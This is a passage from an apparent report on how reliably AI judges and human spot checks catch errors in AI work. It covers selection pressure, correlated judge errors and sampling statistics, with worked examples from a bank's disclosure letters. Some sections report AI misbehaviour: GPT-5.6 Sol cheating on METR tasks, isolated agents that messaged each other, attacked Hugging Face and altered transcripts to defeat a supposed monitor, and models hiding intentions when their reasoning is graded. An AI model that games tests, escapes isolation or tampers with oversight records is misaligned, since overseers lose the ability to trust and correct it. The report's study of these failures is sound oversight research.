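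OpenAI had a comparable problem when it discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers who want to monitor that reasoning try not to grade it, because a model penalized for stating a bad intention may learn to keep the intention without stating it. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the effect was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found this evidence fairly convincing, and its author estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI could correct the grading for future models, but it could only look for signs of damage in the models it had already trained, and some doubt remained.

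The bank can avoid much of this by delaying the permanent effects of verdicts. If officers review letters every month, the bank could train only on letters that have already been reviewed. It should also record which verdicts went into each version of the agent, so it knows what to rebuild when someone finds a mistake.

### Many small errors

Assessing stakes one verdict at a time can hide the total harm. If an undisclosed commission costs the average customer $40, one wrong pass hardly matters, but 360 wrong passes a year cost customers $14,400. The total can be much larger for a monitor like Anthropic's, which makes more than a billion decisions a month. Even one wrong pass per million decisions would let through more than 1,000 bad actions a month.

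The objection is correct, and the bank should assess the harm that can build up before it can find and correct a problem, rather than the harm from a single verdict. This total is the harm per error multiplied by the number of errors in that time, and stakes are low only if it is small. A judge that makes many minor mistakes may therefore still be low-stakes if the bank reviews its work every week.

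People's mistakes also add up, so a large total harm from an evaluator's errors is not by itself a reason to keep the work with people. If officers read every letter and missed 10% of the deficient ones, they would wrongly pass 20 a month. Delegation would then account for 10 of the evaluator's 30 wrong passes and $400 of the $1,200 monthly harm.

Multiplying the cost of one error by the number of errors can also understate the harm. A regulator may treat one missing disclosure as an oversight and 360 identical ones as grounds for suspending the bank's license, in which case the last few letters cost far more than $40 each. Actions that are harmless separately may also be harmful together. An agent that copies 100 customer records a day to an outside server will have copied 10,000 after 100 days, though a monitor that judges each transfer on its own might reasonably pass every one. Someone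 would have to add up the transfers to find the problem, because checking the verdicts individually wouldn't reveal a mistake.

The critic's argument is therefore strongest for errors that share a cause, or whose harm grows faster than their number. Both kinds are more likely when one judge decides every case, because that judge's blind spots affect every decision, whereas a dozen officers might overlook different things.

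### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Finding a mistake quickly helps only if there is still time to act on it. For some tasks, the event that would reveal the mistake is the one people are trying to prevent. Charlie Griffin calls these tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note he wrote for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. If a doctor tests a drug by giving it to a patient and it kills him, the doctor gets clear evidence of the mistake almost immediately, but too late to save the patient.

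Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug on patients is direct but dangerous, while testing it on cells in a petri dish is safe but may give results that don't carry over to people. Many tasks have useful options in between. Someone training an AI system to make money could reward it for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally for raising the value of a whole company. Each step measures the goal more directly and risks more money, but a company could survive several failures and learn from them.

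He suspects that research on making AI systems safe may lack those intermediate steps. Nobody can release a misaligned system more capable than any human, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. The safe alternative is to ask whether the research looks good to human evaluators, but optimizing for that could produce research that only looks good. This problem differs from vague criteria because everyone might agree that the system had failed, but only after it was too late to correct it.

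As Griffin says, the seriousness of the problem depends on how much today's experiments reveal about far more capable systems, and on whether capabilities grow smoothly or jump. A reader replied that progress has so far been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. If that continues, each model could provide evidence about a successor that is only slightly more capable. This is reassuring about faults that grow gradually, such as careless mistakes in long tasks, but less so about a model that behaves well until it has the opportunity to do serious damage, because it would pass every small test before then.

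In RELEASE, the developer can release the model in stages, first to its own staff and then to a few hundred customers, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This gives more direct evidence than laboratory tests and exposes fewer people to a mistake than a full release would. But withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model, others can keep using their copies whatever the developer later discovers.

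The developer would have the same difficulty testing an AI evaluator for this job. It could measure how well the evaluator predicts minor faults, because it can let some of those happen. For catastrophic faults, it would have to rely on substitutes such as expert opinion or models with deliberately planted faults. Even a perfect record could be very weak evidence of the evaluator's skill. If it approved 20 models and all of them proved safe, an evaluator that approved every model would have the same record.

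## Adversarial pressure from the model being judged

The error rates given so far for DISCLOSURE are for letters that nobody picked for their ability to pass. If something in the system favors letters that pass, the judge gets a different mix of letters, and those rates may be inaccurate. Any process that favors passing letters puts adversarial pressure on the judge.

### Four degrees of pressure

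DISCLOSURE could involve any of four degrees of pressure:

1. None. The agent writes one letter per customer, and a rejected letter goes to a compliance officer.
2. Selection. The agent rewrites a rejected letter until a version passes, or writes ten versions and sends the one with the highest score.
3. Training. The bank trains the agent on the judge's scores, which makes the agent more likely to write whatever the judge passes.
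4. Deception. The agent works out what the judge looks for and writes a letter meant to mislead it.

Only deception requires intent, which here means the model's plan includes giving the judge a false impression. Harmless hoverflies look like wasps because birds ate more of the ones that didn't. Selection and training can likewise produce misleading letters without any intent to mislead. People can also apply the pressure. In RELEASE, a developer who adjusts the model after each failed safety test and releases the first version that passes is selecting for passing the test.

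This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms. In the regressional one, the score tracks quality imperfectly, so luck accounts for part of the top letter's score. In the extremal one, hard optimization produces letters unlike any the bank used to test the judge. In the causal one, the agent changes something that usually accompanies quality, such as length, without improving the quality. In the adversarial one, the agent deliberately manipulates the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its results as unlikely to cover the adversarial mechanism, because the models it studied weren't capable enough to use it.

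### What selection does to a good judge

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If 900 of 1,000 submissions are good, it passes 855 good answers and 5 bad ones, so about 0.6% of its passes are wrong. If only 100 are good, it passes 95 good answers and 45 bad ones, and about 32% of its passes are wrong. In general, if *g* is the share of submissions that are good, *t* is the pass rate for good answers and *f* is the pass rate for bad ones, then

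$$\text{share of passes that are wrong} = \frac{(1-g)f}{gt + (1-g)f}$$

If a judge passes 5% of bad answers and the agent can try again after each rejection, the chance that at least one of ten bad answers passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the verdicts are independent.

Retrying also helps good work pass, so its overall effect depends on how much of the work is good. Suppose the agent always writes an adequate letter for 900 customers and never does for the other 100, perhaps because it has no data on family ties. It rewrites each rejected letter, making at most ten attempts per letter, including the first.

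| Tries allowed | Adequate letters passed | Deficient letters passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 898 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 900 | 14 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 900 | 40 | 4.3% |

The second try is probably worth allowing. A letter that first passes on its third try is twice as likely to be deficient as adequate, and the third to tenth tries together add about 2 adequate letters and 30 deficient ones. With unlimited tries, all 100 deficient letters would eventually pass. The bank should therefore cap the number of tries and record how many each letter took.

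Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming. They let models resubmit code until it passed a limited set of tests, then checked the passing code against a much fuller set. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of tries was often below ten, even with no penalty for extra tries. For weak models, it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one. Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, so some couldn't match a single try by GPT-4o no matter how many tries they had. The models are old, but the same reasoning applies to any judge that sometimes passes bad work.

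### Why independence usually fails

Some tasks are much harder than others, so a model's tries at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which a small model, Llama-3-8B, solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of problems. With the measured success rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Those problems are like the bank's 100 hopeless customers, for whom extra tries can only produce wrong passes.

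The judge's verdicts on different versions of a letter are also related. If the agent makes the same mistake in all ten versions and the judge reacts to it the same way each time, the chance of a wrong pass stays at 5% instead of rising to 40%, as it would if the verdicts were independent. This dependence can protect the bank, although each rewrite gives the agent a chance to find a version that the judge treats differently.

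Second opinions help the bank less when judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the bank requires three judges to pass each letter. If each judge independently passes 5% of deficient letters, all three will pass only one in 8,000. If they all miss the same letters, they will pass one in 20. Iyengar reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of wrong answers get past at least six of eight AI judges.

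Taking a majority vote can make matters worse. If each judge has an 80% chance of passing a particular wrong answer, a majority of three will pass it 90% of the time. Voting also helps correct answers pass, so the share of passes that are correct falls only if wrong passes increase by a larger factor. Iyengar found that more votes lowered that share on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

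### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

A judge without an answer key relies on its own beliefs, so it is likely to pass a wrong answer that it would also have given. This could happen even when the judge and the judged model come from different developers, because models are often trained on similar data and in similar ways.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how similar two models' mistakes are. Its score, CAPA, corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa. It compares how often the models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions with how often independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure of how often they choose the same option takes account of the probability each model gives to each option. For example, two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would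 choose the same option 65.3% of the time. If two models with that accuracy instead choose the same option 80% of the time, their score is about 0.42.

In one study, nine AI judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. That figure overstates the problem, because capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve high scores. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

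Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The evidence is correlational, and the similarity scores come only from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture.

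In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges with 8% error rates would both be wrong on 0.64% of items; 7.7 times that is about 5%, well over half of each judge's errors. Some of this overlap may come from the reference labels, since accurate judges will all appear wrong wherever the label is wrong. Even a 3% error rate in the labels could account for much of it.

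Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The table adds results from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
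|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if the judges were independent. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of votes measures the information in the votes and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed each of its members.

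These panel studies measure what judges share with one another. For DISCLOSURE, it matters more how many of the agent's own mistakes the judge misses. Suppose the judge passes 5% of deficient letters in a general test but 60% of those the agent writes, because both overlook family ties. If 90% of letters are adequate, the share of passes that are wrong rises from 0.6% to 6.6%, even if the agent never retries or intends to deceive.

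### Does a judge from another family help?

The best evidence that it does comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. The paper measures a judge's usefulness by its "verifier gain", the percentage of the submissions it passes that are correct minus the percentage of all submissions that are correct. In the earlier example with 10% good submissions, 68% of passes are correct, so the gain is 58 percentage points.

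Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers of their own and from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Across families, judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and are well behind the best models of late 2026, but the comparison directly tests the relationship between the judge and the model being judged.

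A smaller experiment is less conclusive. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Song also excluded one set of same-model reviews because he couldn't confirm where the records came from, and describes the rest as unverified.

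Hossain and colleagues found that choosing frontier judges from different providers made almost no difference to how correlated their errors were. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Between frontier and small open-weight judges, it was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges were less accurate and the mixed panel did best.

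Changing the kind of judge doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

A judge from another model family is therefore a sensible default, especially compared with letting a model grade itself, but the bank shouldn't assume that such a judge will have different blind spots from the agent. The bank could run several candidate judges on 100 of its agent's letters that officers have already found deficient and see which judge misses the fewest. This would measure the shared errors that matter for DISCLOSURE, except any that the officers also overlook.

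### More checking and more hidden error

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of checking it. Automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but verifying the result depends on scarce human time. Each firm then has a reason to deploy work it can't verify, because it keeps the gains while other people bear part of the risk. Measured activity and undiscovered errors both rise. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI makes this worse by creating false confidence, since the checker shares blind spots with the system it checks.

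Some invented numbers for the bank illustrate the argument. Officers check 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly letters. If 5% of letters are deficient and the officers catch every deficient letter they read, they stop 50 and the other 450 go out. The bank then buys a judge that reads every letter and, reassured, expands to 50,000 letters a month. If the judge misses 60% of the 2,500 deficient letters, 1,500 go out, more than three times as many as before, even though the share of letters checked has risen from 10% to 100%.

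The judge has still done some good, because a smaller share of letters now goes out deficient. The harm comes from the expansion, which the bank might not have approved if it had known the judge's miss rate. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show that firms behave this way. Its claim about false confidence also depends on how strongly errors are correlated, which the bank can measure for its own agent and judge.

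### Training against the judge

When a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, rising scores stop being good evidence of rising quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reason before scoring with small judges that don't. Models trained with either kind eventually earned very high scores from their own judge. But scores from a much larger judge, which took no part in the training, fell to a very low level for the models trained with non-reasoning judges. For the models trained with reasoning judges, the larger judge's scores peaked higher and then declined less as training continued. The larger judge is also a model and could be wrong, but developers who looked only at the scores used in training would have had no warning.

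The bank could easily misread the same signs. Suppose that training leaves the share of deficient letters at 10% but raises the judge's pass rate for them from 5% to 50%. The judge's overall pass rate rises from 86% to 90.5%, which looks like progress, but the share of passed letters that are deficient rises from 0.6% to 5.5%. To detect this increase, the bank needs a check that it never uses for training, such as an officer's review of a random sample.

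### Signs of pressure in 2026

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same setup. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

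| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it worked honestly, and counting it as success rewards the wrong skill. Discarding it leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

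Training can reward a shortcut that no model planned, so cheating of this kind doesn't prove intent. The evidence of intent is stronger in the July incident, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway.

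METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing answer keys. The agents could already produce the required answers. But they believed a model would read the transcripts of their work and disqualify any agent that had found its answer improperly, so they researched ways to alter those transcripts. METR found alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

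As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. Agents can therefore try to defeat a judge because they believe it exists, even if it doesn't. The incident also shows that reading transcripts accurately is not enough if the agent can change what the judge reads. Like the fixed checks for DISCLOSURE, the judge needs records that the agent can't edit.

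METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was overt enough to detect, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct. A drop in detected cheating wouldn't by itself show whether a model cheats less or hides it better. METR's investigators faced a related difficulty in the Hugging Face case, where they had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

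## Whether people can check a useful sample

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on compliance officers re-reading some of the judge's verdicts. These spot checks tell the bank how good its judge is only under four conditions:

1. The officers check enough letters.
2. The sample reaches the kinds of letter on which the judge goes wrong.
3. The officers can tell a deficient letter from an adequate one.
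4. The judge's verdict doesn't sway them.

When one of these conditions fails, the officers tend to find few or no errors, just as they would if the judge were excellent.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share *p* of a judge's passes are wrong, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks *n* passes at random. The chance that she finds no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If she finds none, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value she can't rule out satisfies

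$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3. The table applies it to items that take ten minutes each to check, such as transcripts of short agent runs.

| Wrong passes to rule out | Clean checks needed | Hours of work | Clean checks if reviewers catch 70% of errors |
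|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 | 430 |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 4,300 |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 43,000 |

The last column is larger because reviewers who catch 70% of errors see them at a rate of only 0.7*p*. Finding one error raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

In the improved version of DISCLOSURE, 200 of the month's 10,000 letters are deficient, and the judge passes 30 of them. Suppose it also rejects 30 adequate letters, so it passes 9,800 in total. If officers spend 20 hours checking 200 of the passed letters at random, they have a 54% chance of finding no wrong passes. That result would rule out only an error rate above 1.5%, or 147 letters. For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong pass, they need to check about 980 letters, which takes 98 hours. They would expect to find three, which is consistent with anything from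 about 6 to 87 wrong passes in the month.

A sample of 200 is still useful for detecting a sharp rise in errors. If wrong passes became ten times as common, the officers would almost certainly notice, since the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 0.2%. The samples would also add up to 1,000 checks after five months, though by then 150 deficient letters would have gone out.

The other two cases are at opposite extremes. In ANSWER KEY, a teacher who needs five seconds per answer can make 3,000 checks in a little over four hours. In RELEASE, there are only three decisions a year, and even if all three were correct, that would be consistent with an error rate of up to 63%.

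### Reaching the errors with fewer checks

Random sampling requires no knowledge of where the errors are. Other methods need fewer checks but depend on additional assumptions.

In stratified sampling, the bank divides the passed letters into groups and samples some groups more heavily. Suppose 980 of the passed letters concern funds with unusual fee arrangements, and these letters contain 24 of the 30 wrong passes. If the officers check 150 of them and 50 of the others, the chance of finding no wrong passes falls from 54% to about 2%. But if all 30 are among the other letters, the chance rises to 84%. The estimate for the lightly sampled group is crude, because each error found in those 50 checks stands for 176 letters. Stratified sampling is therefore better for finding errors than for counting them, unless every group gets a reasonable number of checks.

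In ANSWER KEY, the answers fall naturally into 50 groups, one per question. The teacher could find most wrong reference answers by reading four rejected answers per question, or 200 in all.

The bank can also seed errors by planting letters with known omissions. Suppose it gives the judge 100 of these and the judge passes 15. The officers then read the 200 real letters that the judge rejected that month and confirm that 170 are deficient. If the judge also caught 85% of the real deficient letters, there were 200 in total, and 30 got through. The officers read for 20 hours instead of 98, although someone also had to write the planted letters. With only 100 planted letters, the number of deficient letters that got through could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 52.

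This calculation assumes that the planted omissions are as hard to catch as the agent's own. If the judge misses 15% of planted omissions but 40% of real ones, it passed about 113 deficient letters, not 30. Seeding also doesn't identify which real letters the judge wrongly passed.

#### Choosing an informative subset

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores correlate with human scores by having people label only a subset of the items, chosen with the help of other models. Several other models score every item, and the method calculates how well the judge agrees with them overall. It then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to the overall figure.

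In tests of five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels, a method for choosing which items people label reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5% compared with random selection. In a medical example with experts at $500 an hour, 25 labels were enough instead of 50, which saved about $1,042.

The benefit is less dependable than these averages suggest. When Unell and colleagues averaged over 40 trials, their method beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but it won only 53.8% of individual trials. A bank would normally choose a subset once, so it should expect to do only slightly better than by choosing at random. The method also assumes that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models is typical of its agreement with people, which is doubtful where the models make the same mistakes.

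This method is also unsuitable for rare errors. A subset of 50 passed letters would contain an average of 0.15 wrong passes, so random subsets of that size will reveal little about these errors, however one chooses among them. Unell and colleagues warn against treating their reliability estimate as a measure of accuracy.

### Correcting the judge's count

A judge that makes mistakes can still help the bank estimate how many letters are deficient, if the bank knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Let *c* be the share of deficient letters that the judge rejects, *w* the share of adequate letters that it rejects and *d* the share of all letters that are deficient. The judge's overall rejection rate is then

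$$r = c\,d + w\,(1-d), \quad\text{so}\quad d = \frac{r-w}{c-w}$$

In DISCLOSURE, *r* is 2%, *c* is 85% and *w* is about 0.3%, which gives the correct share of deficient letters, 2%. But the result is sensitive to *w*. If the bank mistakenly put *w* at 1%, it would conclude that only 1.2% of letters were deficient.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this relationship. Suppose the bank wants to show that fewer than 3% of its agent's letters are deficient. If exactly 3% were deficient, the judge would reject about 2.8% of letters. The bank estimates *c* and *w* from a small set of letters that officers have labeled, then runs the judge on a much larger set. It accepts the claim only if the judge's rejection rate on the larger set is below 2.8% by a safety margin, which is wider when there are fewer human labels.

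The correction can be worse than using the officers' labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when it helps in large samples. For a bank with a 3% limit, a true rate of 2% and a judge that catches 85% of deficient letters, the judge must wrongly reject fewer than about 0.85% of adequate letters. The improved judge meets this condition, but the judge in the report's first worked table, which wrongly rejected about 2%, would not have met it even with the higher catch rate. When deficient letters are rare, slight uncertainty about how often the judge rejects adequate ones makes the estimated rate of deficient letters very uncertain.

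In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the correction beat human labels alone when the judge was accurate. Prediction-powered inference, a method that uses human labels to adjust the judge's average without modeling its two error rates, usually did better still. Feng and colleagues prefer their own method because it shows the user what is wrong with the judge.

Feng and colleagues' theorem adds an error term to the chosen limit on false acceptances, and the term shrinks only as the labeled set gains both good and bad examples. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they claim for the test. A random set of 100 letters would contain about two deficient ones, far too few to estimate *c*. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise for rare failures. They also assume the human labels are correct, and warn against using the same labels both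 to choose a judge and to measure its error rates.

### Escalating when the judge is unsure

A bank could instead have officers decide the letters about which the judge is least confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version of this with a statistical guarantee for judges that choose the better of two answers. The user specifies how often the judge must agree with the majority of human annotators, and the method finds a confidence threshold that achieves this:

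1. The judge decides about 500 pairs that people have already labeled and gives a confidence for each decision.
2. Starting with the strictest threshold, the method counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it, then calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
3. It lowers the threshold until the bound exceeds the limit, and keeps the last threshold that satisfied it.
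4. On new pairs, a cheap model decides when its confidence is above its threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains.

Models overestimate how often people will agree with them, so their stated confidence is unreliable. Jung and colleagues instead estimate confidence by showing the model examples of several annotators' preferences, having it imitate each annotator, and measuring how much the imitations agree.

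With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as designed. GPT-4 with a simple 90% confidence cutoff met it in 42%. But the system decided only 55.7% of the summary pairs. On conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85%, it decided 63.2%. If people had to decide the rest, they would judge about 3,700 of every 10,000 conversation pairs.

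These targets are also far too lax for DISCLOSURE, where the judge agrees with the officers on 99.4% of letters. Stricter targets need more labels. Even if the judge agreed with people on all 500 labeled pairs, the method could not guarantee a disagreement rate below about 0.5% at the 90% confidence level that Jung and colleagues use.

The guarantee also covers only agreement with the human majority, not correctness. It is an average over all the cases the judge decides, so the judge could be wrong about every family tie and still meet the target. It also requires new cases to resemble the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues tested their method on answers from models that were absent from the labeled set, and it still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the method can handle ordinary changes, but it doesn't show that the method would work against an agent that rewrites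 letters until the judge is confident.

If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the method should leave many cases undecided rather than break its guarantee. A simpler scheme that escalates the 5% of letters with the lowest confidence scores has no such protection. It would pick letters more or less at random, and the bank might still believe its officers were seeing the difficult ones.

### Whether the reviewers can tell

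Reviewers may apply different standards. In an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen relying on it would miss the deadline. A manager has to decide what the answer is for before anyone can count errors. Tallam also cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts, more than half of which didn't report whether their human reviewers agreed.

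Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to check a sample. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, argues that a student's ability to verify an AI's mathematics independently should limit how much of it she delegates. She can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back, but finding a subtle flaw in a proof may take nearly as much skill as writing one. Osano presents no new data, but the same limit plausibly applies to officers who supervise a judge.

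Osano also draws on research into the "ironies of automation", in which automating routine work erodes the skills people need to oversee it. In DISCLOSURE, an officer who reads 200 passed letters a month will see about seven deficient ones in a year. Experienced officers could get out of practice, and new ones may never learn what a deficient letter looks like.

People who watch for rare events also tend to miss more of them as time goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The bank can plant deficient letters to measure this and perhaps counteract it. If it adds ten to each month's 200, about one letter in 21 will be deficient, and after a year it will have 120 results from which to estimate what share of deficient letters its officers catch. Ten results would be too few, since catching seven out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

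#### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions require more knowledge than any one reviewer has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how specialists can help measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions that none of them could answer alone. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient can often rule out heart disease.

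Each question goes to a randomly chosen specialist, who is responsible for one of the *K* possible answers and says whether that answer is correct. Among the questions where the specialist says no, let *q* be the share on which the AI also avoided the excluded answer. The AI's accuracy is then estimated as

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

For example, if there are four options and the AI avoids the excluded one 95% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. Each label carries less information than a full answer, so the user needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. At 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many with four options and 10.4 with ten.

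The estimate is unbiased only if the excluded answer is a random choice among the wrong ones and the specialists don't make mistakes. It measures average accuracy and can't certify an individual answer, so it is more useful for testing a judge than for deciding RELEASE. A biologist and a security expert could each find no danger in their own field, even if the danger came from a combination that neither had considered.

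### Whether the AI's verdict sways the reviewers

A capable reviewer may still defer to the AI. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. With suggestions, the workers were no faster, but they were more confident and their labels moved closer to the model's. The model scored much higher when graded against the assisted labels than against labels made without suggestions.

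The same effect would make the bank's judge look better than it is. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 30 letters a month. Suppose also that officers who don't know the verdict catch 90% of these errors, but officers who see the word "pass" at the top of the letter catch only 50%. From a large enough sample, the first group would estimate 27 wrong passes a month and the second would estimate 15. Because the second group trusted the judge, the bank would think it made half as many wrong passes as it does.

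If the officers know that every letter in the pile has passed, they can infer the verdict even when it is hidden. The bank should therefore mix in the rejected letters, which the officers may need to read anyway, and reveal the verdicts only after the officers have recorded their own. This may not take longer than having officers approve suggested verdicts, since the experiment found that suggestions saved no time.

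### Do people and AI together do better than AI alone?

Combining people with AI should help if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which of them to believe. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public, on questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of human raters 49.9%. The best scheme for choosing between them by confidence was right 69.3% of the time, or on about four more questions than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from luck.

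The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right about 78% of the time. Confidence was a poor basis for choosing, and on the deception questions, which most resemble a safety monitor's work, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with questions on which the model was unsure. Showing them the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so they mostly adopted its correct answers and seldom caught its mistakes.

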